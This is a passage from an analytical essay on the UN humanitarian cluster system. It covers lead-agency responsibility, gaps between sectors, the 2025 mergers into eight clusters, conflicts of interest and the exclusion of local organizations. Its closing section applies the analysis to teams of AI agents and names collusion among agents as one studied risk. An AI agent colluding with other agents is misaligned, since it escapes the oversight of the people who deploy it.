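A cluster gives organizations a place to share information and makes one of them responsible for the sector. Goodin's account concerns only responsibility, so it matters which of the two produced the results.

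| Reported result | Could shared information alone produce it? | What the lead adds |
|---|---|---|
| Databases expose people claiming the same support several times | Yes | Somebody to keep the database going |
| Two organizations discover that they plan the same project | Yes | A way to settle which of them moves |
| Newcomers go to neglected areas | Partly, if they can find out where those are | A known contact when they arrive |
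| UNHCR takes on displaced people in Uganda | No | Responsibility for work outside its usual role |
| Agencies store supplies that the whole sector can use | Partly | A reason to prepare on others' behalf |

The ICRC and Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF), a medical aid organization, stayed outside the cluster system, yet Stoddard and colleagues found them taking part informally in cluster meetings almost everywhere. They went to share information and solve practical problems, and did not have to accept anyone's leadership. Their attendance suggests that information has value even without a lead.

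The Ugandan protection case is less clear. Information revealed the overlap but, as with the two camps, was not enough to determine which organization should go where. The members decided that themselves through discussion, and the lead may have done no more than call the meeting.

The kind of work that grew is better evidence that the lead mattered. If clusters had only spread information, they would probably have reduced overlap in popular sectors but changed little in work that everybody already knew was neglected. Organizations knew before 2005 that few of them did camp management, but this had not changed much. Yet protection and camp management for displaced people in northern Uganda grew once UNHCR became responsible for them. The global appeals can't explain this growth, because in 2007 most of the projects they paid for were unfinished and had hardly reached the field. Increased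 country funding might explain part of it. UNHCR also had an interest in crediting its lead role, which brought it staff and money, but its partners credited the role too.

The two functions are also hard to separate because leads produced much of the information. Sector meetings and tables of who does what and where existed before the clusters. Under the clusters, particular agencies had to keep the tables up to date, and several told Stoddard and colleagues that they were improving them because of their new responsibilities. When no agency is responsible for collecting shared information, each can leave the task to others, as the half-empty stock register of 2005 shows.

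Being named lead did not by itself make an agency useful, however. Stoddard and colleagues found that agencies with little presence in an area coordinated poorly there because they lacked credibility and local knowledge. Cluster members valued leadership most where the lead had brought in more staff and resources. Some of the apparent benefit of having a lead may therefore have come from the presence of a large agency, in which case the cluster's contribution was to give that agency a reason to come.

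### How well informed the agencies were

Aid organizations after 2005 were better informed than before, but they were far from knowing all the needs and one another's plans.

Cluster coordinators in Myanmar sometimes changed every few weeks, and those who left often took their manuals and computer files with them. OCHA's tables were usually not detailed enough for planning in a particular district. They also generally did not distinguish projects under way from those that were only planned and might never be funded, so an area could appear covered when nobody was working there. In Uganda, UNHCR and OCHA recorded similar information in incompatible systems. A more ambitious database in Gaza proved very costly to set up, almost impossible to maintain and difficult for local organizations to use.

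Many country heads of lead agencies came from development work and did not know what the clusters they represented were doing, though staff below them often did. The heads in Congo were better informed because OCHA supplied the information separately.

We therefore cannot tell directly from the clusters whether Goodin is right about fully informed agents. The most relevant cases are problems that persisted even though organizations knew about them. Organizations repeated needs assessments, but out of self-interest. Leads also left open local gaps that they knew about in 2007, and in most of these cases they were waiting for money or partners.

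A gap can persist because no organization has been assigned the work, even when all of them want the need met. The IASC had this kind of gap in mind in 2006 when it wrote that gaps should not persist "because there are no clearly assigned responsibilities". Steets and colleagues discussed poor information, lack of resources, and insecurity or lack of access as possible causes of gaps, but they did not treat unassigned work as a separate cause. Their findings therefore cannot show how many gaps of this kind the clusters had closed.

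## Dividing the work by sector, by place or by population

Most of the gaps that clusters closed in their first years lay within a single sector. Needs that fall between two sectors are harder for clusters to meet, because each lead can reasonably think the other is responsible. This problem can arise however relief work is divided. Clusters divide it by sector, but aid organizations can also divide it by place, which they call area-based coordination, or by population, as UNHCR does with refugees.

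Goodin does not say which division is best. In his examples each person has one protector, such as a citizen's state or a patient's doctor, whereas clusters assign a lead to each need. He could accept either arrangement, since he judges an assignment by how well it gets general duties carried out, though his reasons for assigning responsibility favour different divisions. People do better work when they specialize, which is a reason to divide by sector. But nobody can know many cases well, and some people need an advocate, which favours assigning each family to one organization that sees all its problems.

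### One family under three systems

Suppose fighting drives a family of six from its village to the edge of a town in the same country, where it camps in a farmer's field. The family has too little food, and the baby is malnourished. The grandmother needs insulin, two children are out of school, and the family has lost the deeds to its land. The eldest daughter is afraid to use the latrines at night because the path is unlit.

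Seven of today's eight clusters deal with some part of this work, and seven organizations lead those clusters worldwide. Dividing the work by sector makes it easy to bring specialist knowledge to each problem. The health coordinator can find out which clinics in the country stock insulin, and the water coordinator can see that people in one district get 5 litres a day while people in the next get 15.

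But no cluster lead is responsible for the family as a whole. The unlit path could fall to the water and sanitation cluster, which deals with latrines, to the protection cluster, which deals with violence, or to the cluster that manages sites. As in the volunteer's dilemma, each lead has some reason to leave it to the other two. No lead weighs the family's needs against one another, either. If the father sells the food ration to buy insulin, the food cluster still counts the family as fed.

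Under area-based coordination, one coordinator would be responsible for all sectors in the district. The family would have one office to go to, and nobody would have to decide which sector a lamp belongs to. An NGO that works on water, shelter and schools could go to one meeting instead of three. Local sector meetings had been increasing before the funding cuts of 2025. Humanitarian Advisory Group, a research and consulting organization, reports that the number of local clusters, sector groups and sub-groups rose from 1,011 in 2022 to 1,153 in 2023.

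The district coordinator, however, may not know how to store insulin, and cannot see that people in the next district get three times as much water. Someone responsible for both districts would have to compare them. If the family moves to another district to look for work, it would have to start again with a new coordinator.

Geographical boundaries can also leave people out. After the 2005 earthquake in Pakistan, the camp cluster's strategy excluded people in settlements of fewer than 50 tents. UN response plans now exclude people in a similar way on a much larger scale, according to allAfrica's *Hyper-Prioritisation No Longer Makes Sense. Here's Why*. The number of people whom planners recorded as in need fell from 339 million in 2023 to 239 million in 2026, although displacement and hunger had worsened by most measures. The number fell partly because planners changed how they counted and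 partly because they set tighter geographical limits on the areas they considered.

If the family had crossed a border, it would come under UNHCR's Refugee Coordination Model. UNHCR supports the host government and coordinates the NGOs and other agencies helping refugees. ICVA describes a mandate covering refugees' protection, material assistance and longer-term solutions, carried out through eight regional plans in 51 countries. UNHCR's role is therefore much closer than a cluster lead's to that of Goodin's doctor. One reason to treat refugees separately is that they have lost the protection of their own state, while the family in the field still has a government that is supposed to look after it.

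The disadvantage of dividing work by population is that people with similar needs can fall into different categories. In 2004 UNHCR had a mandate for people from Darfur who had crossed into Chad, but no agency had one for those still in Darfur.

Refugees also depend heavily on one agency's budget. By October 2026 UNHCR had raised only 35 per cent of the $8.5 billion it needed for the year and had cut its staff from 20,000 to just under 12,000 since 2024, according to The Straits Times' *UN refugee agency's funding shortfall is impacting refugees worldwide, its chief says* (2026). In Ethiopia, the registration of tens of thousands of refugees from South Sudan and Eritrea had stopped. Refugees may lose several kinds of help at once when UNHCR runs short of money, whereas a shortfall at a cluster lead may affect one kind. Clusters share this weakness to a lesser degree, since UNICEF leads three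 of the eight.

### How clusters coordinate with one another

Aid organizations use an inter-cluster coordination group to try to cover needs that fall between sectors. The Logistics Cluster's *Humanitarian Response Architecture*, a chapter of a guide for aid workers, describes how the group works. The head of OCHA's office in the country, or a delegate, chairs it. Its members are the cluster coordinators and people who follow issues that affect every sector, such as gender. They try to agree on one plan across sectors, organize needs assessments together, keep their funding appeals consistent, and look for gaps and duplication. The group takes direction from the Humanitarian Country Team and refers problems to it.

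If the protection coordinator raises the unlit path at one of these meetings, the water coordinator may agree to order lamps along with the next latrines. If all three coordinators decline, OCHA cannot order any of them to act and has to take the question to the country team. The Humanitarian Coordinator is the only official in this chain who is responsible for all of the family's needs, but is also responsible for everyone else in the country and is unlikely to hear about one path. The group is therefore more likely to solve problems that many families share and that at least one coordinator has noticed.

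Another solution is to let the family set its own priorities. Chaiban and Waaijman recommended more "multipurpose cash", which a household can spend on whatever it needs most, so the father would not have to sell food to buy insulin. Cash is less useful for things a family cannot buy alone, such as lighting on a shared path, and of little use where the shops are empty. Chaiban and Waaijman also proposed packages of services that combine several sectors, and a shared pool of information staff so that organizations no longer keep conflicting tables.

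### Where the refugee and cluster systems meet

Suppose refugees from a neighbouring country live in the same town. UNHCR would coordinate their water supply, and the water cluster would coordinate the supply for the family in the field, perhaps from the same well. Two organizations might then make separate plans and separate funding appeals for one water supply. If the eldest son married a refugee, the couple would fall under both systems.

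According to UNHCR's *Cluster Approach* (2025), an entry in the agency's emergency handbook, clusters do not operate in refugee emergencies. Where refugees and internally displaced people live in the same area, staff are to follow a 2014 joint note by UNHCR and OCHA. In 2025, Chaiban and Waaijman still found fragmentation and confusion in such places. They recommended joint appeals for everyone affected and the use of clusters where appropriate, even when UNHCR leads a refugee operation, with a refugee expert working alongside the clusters.

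Either choice has a drawback. If clusters take over the refugees' water, the town can have one water plan, but the refugees partly lose the advantage of having a single agency responsible for them. In June 2025, the heads of the IASC organizations supported streamlining coordination in these mixed settings and gave UNHCR and OCHA the task of simplifying the refugee model. UNHCR's handbook entry dates from August 2025.

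### The proposal of June 2025

Tom Fletcher, the Emergency Relief Coordinator (ERC), set out a general reform, the Humanitarian Reset, in March 2025, as donors were cutting aid. Humanitarian funding in 2025 was $33 billion, 30 per cent below its 2022 peak, according to figures published by allAfrica. Chaiban and Waaijman completed their proposal for the clusters on 9 June.

There were then 11 global clusters. The protection cluster also had four sub-groups, called Areas of Responsibility, which dealt with child protection, gender-based violence, mine action, and housing, land and property. Chaiban and Waaijman proposed eight clusters and no sub-groups:

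- Shelter, camp management, and housing, land and property would become one cluster.
- Logistics and emergency telecommunications would become one cluster.
- The protection cluster would absorb its three other sub-groups.
- Early recovery would stop being a cluster and become a link to longer-term development work.
- Education, food security, health, nutrition, and water and sanitation would stay as they were.

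They considered whether the clusters had similar expertise and related objectives, and whether they shared members, funding sources, delivery systems and a target population. They also asked whether the clusters dealt with the same government ministries and whether combining resources would make them more efficient. Logistics and telecommunications were an easy case, because WFP led both and both mainly serve other aid organizations. Shelter and camp management were connected in practice, since a camp cannot work without adequate shelters.

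Chaiban and Waaijman rejected a suggestion from other participants in the consultations to merge the health and nutrition clusters. They accepted that the two clusters had some members in common and might use the same distribution systems. But they argued that health agencies concentrate on medical care and nutrition agencies on what people eat, that the two often deal with different ministries, and that a merger could dilute the aims of both. They added that nutrition is tied to food as well as to health.

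The argument about food is the strongest of these. The baby in the field may need both a clinic and more food for the family, so joining nutrition to health would remove the boundary between those two sectors but make the one between nutrition and food harder to cross. The argument about different expertise is weaker, because builders and land lawyers also have different skills, and Chaiban and Waaijman proposed to put them in one cluster. They did not explain how they weighed each criterion. UNICEF, Chaiban's agency, leads the nutrition cluster, which is a reason to examine the argument closely but not to reject it.

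They rejected merging shelter with water and sanitation for similar reasons, adding that many people who need clean water have not lost their homes.

Merging into eight clusters would cut the number of pairs that might have to coordinate from 105, counting the 11 clusters and the four sub-groups as 15 groups, to 28. But a merger moves a boundary inside a cluster without removing it. If someone attacked the daughter, specialists in child protection and in gender-based violence would still have to work out who should help her, though a single lead could now decide. The merger would not help with the unlit path, because water, protection and site management would remain in three separate clusters.

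Chaiban and Waaijman worried most about losing expertise. If specialists left after a merger, the response could cost more, work less well and be harder to expand in a new emergency. They also warned that a uniform global model could suit some countries badly and leave people unsure who was responsible for what, and that closing clusters too early could weaken the national bodies meant to take over. Their remedies included transferring knowledge during mergers and defining roles clearly. But they observed that the main difficulty so far had been carrying out existing policies, and their remedies face the same difficulty.

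One proposed response to the risk of a uniform model was to let country teams choose their own clusters. A country with little acute malnutrition might have no nutrition cluster, and one person might coordinate two clusters in a province. The IASC had already told country teams in its manual that they did not need every cluster and should find "coordination solutions" to suit their own situation.

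They did not estimate how much money the mergers would save, and recommended that the IASC work this out afterwards. The saving is likely to be small compared with the cuts. Coordination cost about 1.4 per cent of aid, according to figures in the 2007 and 2010 evaluations. If that is still roughly right, closing every cluster would make up about one-twentieth of the 30 per cent fall in funding. Including the time that members spend on coordination would raise the cost to nearly 4 per cent of aid, and the share of the fall made up to about one-eighth. The better argument for merging is therefore that aid workers might make decisions faster and consider a family's needs together.

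Chaiban and Waaijman thought that the clusters could be consolidated further, but that this would probably require a fundamental rethink of the system, "potentially including standing it down".

### What the donors wanted and what the IASC agreed

The day after Chaiban and Waaijman finished, the officials responsible for humanitarian aid in 20 governments and the European Union wrote to Fletcher (Heusgen, Wyatt and colleagues, 2025). Together, these donors provided almost two-thirds of the funding at the time. They asked for a smaller coordination system, globally and in each country, that kept its essential technical capacity. They also wanted more area-based coordination across sectors below the national level, shared transport and data services, and more money in pooled funds.

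Their boldest request was for the country directors of the UN relief agencies to report directly to the Humanitarian Coordinator. Chaiban and Waaijman had proposed only a secondary, "dotted" reporting line, and only for cluster coordinators. A direct line would matter more to a family in the field than any merger, because the Humanitarian Coordinator could then tell an agency to fix a practical problem, such as lighting a path. The direct line would not bind NGOs, which do much of the work.

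The heads of the IASC organizations met on 17 June. According to the IASC's *Bi-Annual Meeting Summary Record and Action Points* (2025), they broadly agreed on simplifying the clusters, wanted to allow for differences between countries, and called for greater ambition. They considered it essential to keep expertise on gender and gender-based violence at every level. The action points did not include direct reporting lines. The Norwegian Refugee Council, an NGO that works with displaced people, understood the outcome as more definite and told its partners that the heads had endorsed the proposals, including wider use of area-based coordination.

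### What had changed by late 2026

The IASC organizations largely carried out the plan for the global clusters. The current list, as the Logistics Cluster gives it, has eight.

| Cluster | Global lead | Change under the Reset |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter, Land and Site Coordination | IOM and IFRC | Combines shelter, camp management, and housing, land and property; new leads |
| Protection | UNHCR | Absorbed child protection, gender-based violence and mine action |
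| Logistics and Telecommunications | WFP | Combines two clusters that WFP already led |
| Food Security | WFP and FAO, the UN's food and agriculture agency | No merger |
| Health | WHO | No merger |
| Nutrition | UNICEF | No merger |
| Education | UNICEF | No merger |
| Water, Sanitation and Hygiene | UNICEF | No merger |

The shelter merger was the only one that changed a cluster's global leadership. Country teams had already tried similar combinations, and the Global Shelter Cluster's *SAG meeting* (2025) slides show merged clusters in six countries, including Nigeria, Myanmar and Afghanistan. Agreeing on a global lead still took five months after the June meeting. NRC offered to lead and then withdrew, while IOM and UNHCR discussed which of them should be the UN co-lead, according to the Global Shelter Cluster's October *SAG Meeting Notes* (2025). IOM and the IFRC were chosen in mid-November.

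UNHCR gave up the global role but kept the clusters it led in individual countries, according to the Global Shelter Cluster's *Strategic Advisory Group Meeting Notes* (2025). The lead in those countries would therefore not have changed in January 2026.

The new arrangement ended the division of shelter work by cause of displacement. UNHCR had led on shelter for people displaced by conflict and the IFRC after natural disasters, but IOM and the IFRC now share responsibility for both. In the IFRC's announcement (2026), its head, Jagan Chapagain, said the cluster's remit "starts with where people actually live". The cluster's planned work includes managing sites and coordinating areas, so it is organised partly by area within a system organised by sector. NRC continues to lead on housing, land and property, including lost deeds.

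The announcement does not specify which of the two leads would be provider of last resort, a duty the IFRC once refused. Organizations that share the lead in a country have to agree on this, and it would make sense for the global leads to do the same.

In protection, the merger began with planning documents. The Global Protection Cluster's *Consolidated Response Framework* (2025) gave countries a common set of activities and indicators, one chapter in each response plan, and a single table of who does what. The chapter still had to show child protection, gender-based violence and mine action clearly. The Global Protection Cluster reports that the global staff formed one team by February 2026 and that the IASC issued its own guidance in March.

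The merged, WFP-led Logistics and Telecommunications Cluster became active in Lebanon on 16 March 2026, according to the Logistics Cluster. The two staffs were not yet fully combined. In May the telecommunications side held its own plenary, with its own global coordinator, according to the Emergency Telecommunications Cluster's *2026 Logistics and Telecommunications Cluster (Telecoms) Plenary Meeting* (2026).

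Meanwhile, according to the Health Cluster's *Humanitarian Programme Cycle implementation package*, the IASC was reducing the number of operations with a Humanitarian Coordinator from 28 to 20, and clusters in Cameroon, Colombia and Nigeria were preparing to close. These closures matter far more to a displaced family in Nigeria than the mergers do. Whether anyone takes over the work depends on the authorities and the organizations that remain.

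### The case for less change and the case for more

Before the June meeting, the UN Population Fund (UNFPA) objected to losing the sub-group on gender-based violence, which it led. In a letter to Fletcher, UNFPA (2025) argued that every cluster can reduce the risk of violence, for example by lighting latrines, but that helping survivors takes specialists. It estimated that 92 million people would need prevention or support services in 2025. It also wanted this work to be represented equally in decisions.

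A merged cluster can keep its specialists if somebody pays for them, and the heads of the IASC organizations said they wanted to keep them. Separate representation for each specialty is harder to preserve, because in a meeting of eight cluster coordinators one person now speaks for child protection, mine clearance and survivors of rape. That person may give less time to the work with the smallest budget. If services for survivors get worse, it will be hard to tell whether the merger or the funding cuts caused the decline, because both came at once.

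Those who want more change think the mergers leave the main problems untouched. NRC's *Cluster reform recommendations* (2025) accepted the aims of the June proposal but argued that people would also have to change how they work and make decisions to achieve them. The United States, which had not signed the donors' letter, backed the Reset at a UN meeting in June 2026 and pressed for agencies to integrate their data and supply chains, according to Alwihda Info's *Les États-Unis appuient les réformes de l'ONU pour une aide humanitaire optimisée* (2026).

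A former aid official went further in The National's *It’s time the UN considered letting others do the delivering* (2026), arguing that structures built for one crisis tend to become permanent, and that agencies which shrink when money is short grow again when it returns. The official proposed paying private companies, where appropriate, to handle everything from buying supplies to distributing them. Humanitarian organizations would define the results they wanted, set standards and check the work independently.

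The evidence is one operation for people stranded in a desert, in a country the official does not name. A private operator took over after the UN had mounted a costly distribution, and did the job for much less. The comparison is hard to judge because there are no figures and the UN's costs also included negotiating access. Contracting would also not settle how to divide the work, because someone would still have to decide whether to give a company one sector, one district or one group of people. This was easy in the desert, where the people were all in one place and had no other source of help. The family at the edge of the town, however, lives among farmers, refugees and other displaced people, many of whom need some of the same things.

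## Divided loyalties and exclusion in lead agencies

The mergers of 2026 redrew the boundaries between clusters, but every cluster still has a lead with its own projects and donors. According to the Global Nutrition Cluster, for example, UNICEF is the lead agency for nutrition, education and water. It also raises money for its own work in all three. A lead in this position has to look after a whole sector while competing with other organizations in it. Governments and local organizations complain that international bodies chose the leads, mostly from among themselves.

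### How the conflict of interest arises

Suppose donors have put $500,000 into a shared fund for water in the flooded district. UNICEF proposes to repair the town's pumping station, which would improve the water supply for 10,000 people. An NGO proposes to truck water to the 8,000 people on the far bank, who have none. Either project would use up the money, so the cluster has to advise the fund which matters more.

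When a cluster coordinator works for UNICEF, the agency pays her salary and has a say in her next post. Her manager needs money to keep the office running and may care little about the cluster. When Steets and colleagues did their fieldwork in 2009, the terms of reference for agencies' country heads usually did not mention clusters, and managers often resented the time their staff spent on coordination.

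The coordinator also collects every organization's plans, drafts the sector's strategy and presents its priorities to donors, so UNICEF can find out what the NGOs intend before it writes its own proposal. Aid workers complained to the evaluators that clusters often served to collect information for lead agencies whose staff could not reach the field.

The coordinator can favour UNICEF without lying. Ranking projects by the number of people they help puts the pumping station first, while ranking them by how badly people need help puts the trucks first. Both criteria are reasonable, and she drafts the paper from which the members choose. When Congo's pooled fund took the choice of projects away from clusters but let them keep setting the criteria, it removed only part of the temptation to favour the lead agency.

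Other members know the sector well enough to notice, and they could object. But Steets and colleagues found that several clusters, especially those led by WFP, UNHCR and sometimes UNICEF, consisted mainly of organizations the lead paid to carry out its projects. An NGO that hopes for another contract from UNICEF has a reason not to object to the pumping station. The rules of the UN's Central Emergency Response Fund added to this dependence, because only UN agencies could apply and NGOs received the money through them. NGOs often asked for direct access to the fund.

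There is less evidence that leads favoured their own projects. Steets and colleagues named financial conflicts of interest as one reason NGOs accepted some leads less readily than others. The best-documented abuse, the bargaining over Congo's pooled fund, involved cluster members generally, so NGOs can evidently favour their own projects too.

One way to avoid conflicts of interest would be to choose leads that have no projects. At the IASC meeting of June 2025, some heads of organizations called for separating those that set standards from those that deliver aid, and for avoiding competition. But a lead without operations has no supplies or staff on the ground, so it could not easily act as provider of last resort, and agencies with little presence in an area had already proved poor coordinators. Much of what makes an operating agency useful as a lead also gives it a conflict of interest,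 so the IASC organizations have mostly tried to limit that conflict.

### Remedies and how well they have worked

One remedy is to appoint a cluster coordinator with no other duties. Many coordinators are "double-hatting", meaning they run the cluster alongside other work for their agency. One might, for example, write UNICEF's proposal and then chair the meeting that ranks it. A full-time coordinator avoids that conflict but still works for the lead agency.

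Full-time coordinators, a partial remedy for divided loyalties, are becoming rarer. According to OCHA's *The Pulse of Humanitarian Coordination 2024* (2025), 64 per cent of national coordination capacity was full-time in 2024, down from 71 per cent the year before, and no country reported full coverage. Below the national level, where organizations decide who works in which village, only 25 per cent of coordinators were full-time, and 61 per cent were double-hatting, meaning they combined coordination with other duties. Humanitarian Action's *Cluster coordination at subnational level* reports that 6 per cent of these local posts were vacant or had no designated coordinator, up from 4 per cent.

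All these figures predate the funding cuts of 2025. In mid-2025 the global cluster coordinators told OCHA that they expected the national figure to fall to 55 per cent in the second half of the year and 32 per cent by January 2026, and warned that the outcome might be worse. These forecasts come from people whose own posts depend on the funding, but a decline is hardly in doubt.

It is less clear that every cluster needs a full-time coordinator, and Binder and colleagues advised against this in Congo except in sudden crises. A coordinator who also runs water projects knows what a pump costs and which roads are open. A full-time post makes most sense where the coordinator has a say over money, because running projects as well does the most harm there.

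A second remedy is to share the lead with an NGO. Steets and colleagues found that this made clusters more credible to other NGOs and let clusters work in places that UN staff could not enter for security reasons. Some NGOs turned the role down because they could not spare anyone, did not know what it would involve, or feared that the UN agency would dominate. Others wanted to stay free to criticize the lead agency, which would be hard to do as its partner. An NGO co-lead can check UNICEF's claims about the pumping station, but it is also an interested party because it has its own projects to fund.

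Reporting to the Humanitarian Coordinator would in principle give the cluster coordinator someone to answer to outside her own agency. Steets and colleagues argued that accountability requires standards, information about what the agency did, and the power to reward or punish it. Outside Congo, the Humanitarian Coordinators had too little of these to make much difference. Many held two or three posts at once, and some lacked a humanitarian background. Even in Congo, the assessments that informed the Coordinator were unofficial.

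The "dotted line" that Chaiban and Waaijman proposed would give the Humanitarian Coordinator better information, but UNICEF would still make the decisions about the cluster coordinator's career. *Empowering Humanitarian Leadership*, another paper written for the Reset, went further and proposed that all UN bodies in a response report operationally to the Humanitarian Coordinator, "without altering administrative lines". The Humanitarian Coordinator could then tell UNICEF to put the far bank first, but UNICEF's headquarters would still judge the country head's performance.

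Scrutiny by other cluster members has probably been the most effective remedy, although nobody planned it. In Congo, organizations presented their projects to one another for discussion, which Steets and colleagues credited with preventing some bad practice. UN agencies had to open their proposals to the same scrutiny by NGOs. Such scrutiny is cheap and needs no new authority, but it is weakest in clusters where most members work for the lead agency.

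### Who leads

OCHA's survey also shows that leadership is spread unevenly. The table gives the survey's 2024 figures as Humanitarian Action reports them, including seats on the advisory groups that set each cluster's strategy.

| | Share of cluster members | Share of leadership roles | Share of advisory group seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN bodies | 7% | 53% | 25% |
| International NGOs | 30% | 25% | 31% |
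| Local and national NGOs | 47% | 7% | 27% |
| Governments and local authorities | 5% | 12% | 7% |
| Red Cross and Red Crescent | 3% | 1% | 3% |

In proportion to their numbers, UN bodies held roughly 50 times as many leadership roles as local and national NGOs. The difference in power is probably larger, because the leadership figures include co-chairs, who may do little more than help to run meetings. The share held by local and national NGOs rose by about two percentage points in 2024, but the share held by governments fell by three, so the combined share of national bodies fell slightly.

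The survey's figures show only who holds the posts. According to Humanitarian Action's *Methodological notes*, OCHA did not try to assess performance or impact, cluster coordinators filled in the questionnaire themselves, and 81 per cent of them responded.

### The charge that clusters displace local bodies

*Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* makes this charge unusually bluntly for a paper from inside the system. It calls the cluster system "blind to context" and describes widespread dissatisfaction with overwhelming international leadership, language problems and a lack of results. The paper draws on consultations with Humanitarian Coordinators, NGOs and UN bodies, and presents its points as trends in those discussions rather than a consensus.

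Clusters can displace local bodies without anyone intending it. International organizations arrive with a ready-made list of sectors and lead agencies. Because they believe speed matters most, they spend little time finding out what coordination already exists. They hold meetings in English or French, often in the capital, and send invitations over the internet. Local groups that do attend may stop coming when they learn that hardly any of the money will reach organizations like theirs. Donors and large NGOs go to the cluster's meetings instead of the ministry's own water meeting, which empties. Steets and colleagues found evidence for most of these steps and concluded that clusters had weakened national ownership of relief in several countries. The effect was clearest in Congo, Uganda and the Palestinian territory, where the authorities were barely consulted beforehand.

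One survey respondent described cluster meetings at which members voted publicly on each other's funding proposals. Members approved the large, well-known organizations at once and eliminated local ones and lesser-known international NGOs. This is one person's account, but a public vote among competitors would probably favour organizations that the others have reason not to offend.

Defenders of the clusters point out that nearly half the members are local and national NGOs, but the table shows why this does not settle the question of exclusion. The NGOs' presence in the advisory groups is better evidence for the defenders, since they held 27 per cent of the seats and at least one sat in 86 per cent of the groups. They also held some leadership position in 15 of the 30 operations that OCHA surveyed.

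Sharing the lead with governments has had mixed results. In 2010, 46 per cent of survey respondents thought clusters had made it easier to involve governments. But where clusters tried to make officials co-chairs, Steets and colleagues found that the officials rarely took an active part, for lack of capacity or political will. Results were somewhat better in Uganda, where clusters increased their efforts to bring in local authorities as co-chairs and some began handing over their information systems.

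Handing the whole cluster to national or local bodies would answer the charge most fully. Humanitarian Advisory Group's *Reform, Reset, Reboot or Repeat* (2025) offers two encouraging cases. The Philippines adapted the cluster system to its own disaster management in 2007, and the government now leads it. In Indonesia, local organizations were at the forefront of coordination after the 2018 Palu earthquake. Both cases concern natural disasters, whereas in a war the government may be one of the combatants, as Sudan's was in Darfur. A cluster run by a ministry might then send water only where the army wanted it.

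In 2024, only 17 per cent of clusters had a transition plan for handing over their work. Cameroon, one of the countries where clusters were preparing to close, was expected to have no full-time national coordinators by January 2026, so coordinators may leave before anyone has taken over their work. Humanitarian Advisory Group warns that involving local organizations only when international ones are leaving is tokenistic.

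The IFRC has promised that the merged shelter cluster will let national and local bodies lead wherever possible, with international partners "supporting rather than substituting local capacity". The share of the cluster's leadership roles that these bodies hold over the next few surveys will be a fair test of the promise.

### Organizations that keep their distance

Some organizations do not want to lead a cluster or work under another agency's lead. The ICRC, for example, works on all sides of armed conflicts, and its staff are safe only if fighters believe it is neutral. In a cluster, it might have to coordinate under an agency that works closely with one of the warring parties.

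This problem is most acute in the protection cluster, whose members share information about abuses. Steets and colleagues noted that the official representing the UN's human rights office at its meetings may also head the human rights section of a UN peacekeeping or political mission. Information an NGO shares about a massacre could therefore reach people with a stake in the conflict. In Haiti, the ICRC left the protection cluster because the cluster was linked to the peacekeeping mission. Similar worries kept other organizations from taking an active part in the cluster in Chad, Somalia and Afghanistan.

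Steets and colleagues found that MSF and the ICRC still took part as "observers", and they met hardly any organizations in the six countries they studied that opposed the clusters on principle. But when the UN named a new relief information website "oneresponse", many NGOs still feared that the UN meant to build a uniform system under its control.

An observer such as the ICRC can prevent duplication by telling the cluster that it is supplying water to the far bank of a river. But the cluster cannot count on the ICRC to stay there, so it must keep a backup plan. The ICRC's independence might still justify the extra planning if its trucks are the only ones that both armies let across.

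### Who may assign, and who may reassign

Clusters in Congo coordinated better than the sector groups they replaced, but Steets and colleagues also named Congo as a place where clusters had undermined local coordination. Both findings can be true, since people can object to who assigned the lead role even when the assignment works well.

Goodin cares more about how well an assignment of responsibility works than about how it came about, and he says little about who may make it. But if visitors to a beach appoint one of themselves as lifeguard when the village already has one, the villagers have a complaint, even if the visitor is the stronger swimmer.

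Goodin's account partly explains why a cluster should not push aside a capable ministry. Foreign relief organizations may get in the ministry's way, and they will eventually leave. Goodin also regards a state as the assigned protector of its own citizens, so foreign organizations are a back-up and should step in only where the state cannot or will not act. The IASC's 2012 rule follows the same reasoning by reserving clusters for cases where national bodies cannot cope.

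He has more trouble with the villagers' wish to choose their own lifeguard even if they choose no better than the visitors would, because his theory gives that wish no weight of its own. A defender could answer that a drowning child does not care who appointed the rescuer. That is convincing during a rescue, but some clusters last for years, and the people who live with the results can reasonably expect a say in who is in charge. Who chooses the lead also matters in practice, because a lead cannot give orders and depends on others accepting its role. Those who think the wrong people chose it will cooperate less.

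Goodin's safeguard is that a community can always reassign a responsibility in another forum. For clusters, that forum is the IASC. The heads of its organizations approve the lead agencies in each country, and one of those heads is the High Commissioner of UNHCR, which is itself a lead agency. In 2025, Chaiban and Waaijman recommended that the agencies involved agree on the global leads among themselves and that the ERC and the heads then endorse the result.

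The record of the heads' meeting in June 2025 lists 22 participants: eleven from UN bodies, including the IOM, nine from NGOs and their networks, and two from the Red Cross and Red Crescent. Senior officials of WFP, WHO, FAO, UNHCR, the IOM and the IFRC attended, all of which now lead clusters. One participant, Nimo Hassan, came from a consortium of NGOs in Somalia, and nobody represented a government. ICVA's *A strategic briefing for NGOs* (2025) describes the drafting of the cluster proposals as "heavily dominated by Cluster Lead Agencies and Cluster Coordinators", but adds that NGOs had several ways to take part. It also cites civil society groups in West and Central Africa, who told the ERC that the promised consultation with national NGOs, local authorities and communities had not meaningfully taken place.

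So the leads are reassigned in a separate forum, as Goodin requires, but largely by the same organizations. This has some merit, because the agencies know what each of them can do, and no one can make an unwilling agency lead well. But the colleagues who review an agency's poor performance may need its goodwill later.

It is hard to establish whether any agency has ever lost its lead because of poor performance. Stoddard and colleagues found no such case in 2007, and the IASC had named UNICEF lead for water in 2005 despite doubts about its leadership in that area. The handover of shelter in January 2026 does not provide an example either. The Global Shelter Cluster recorded the decision without giving a reason, at a time when agencies were short of money. Two months later, UNHCR still led or co-led the merged cluster in 17 of 36 countries, which it explained as a way to keep operations running.

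The IASC would also need to know that a lead was performing poorly before it could remove it for that reason. In 2024 only 64 per cent of clusters had carried out the standard performance review, which collects only insiders' views. *Empowering Humanitarian Leadership* proposed that local communities evaluate the international response themselves, and that their views count in the performance assessments of Humanitarian Coordinators and the heads of OCHA's offices, but it did not propose the same for lead agencies.

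## What the clusters suggest for organizing many AI agents

Much of the trouble with cluster leads arises because they raise their own money, depend on partners who value their independence, and often learn of one another's plans late. AI agents might have few of these problems. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (a system that learns from large amounts of text to produce its own) works towards a goal by taking actions, such as searching the web or running code, and reacting to the results. Developers often run several agents on the same job, typically as copies of one model.

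Suppose many such agents shared a good aim, such as getting relief to as many people as possible. This is a large assumption because developers can fail to give an AI system the aims they intend, but it lets us examine Goodin's claim more cleanly than we can with aid organizations. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes miscoordination, conflict and collusion among AI agents, and agents that shared a good aim would mainly risk miscoordination.

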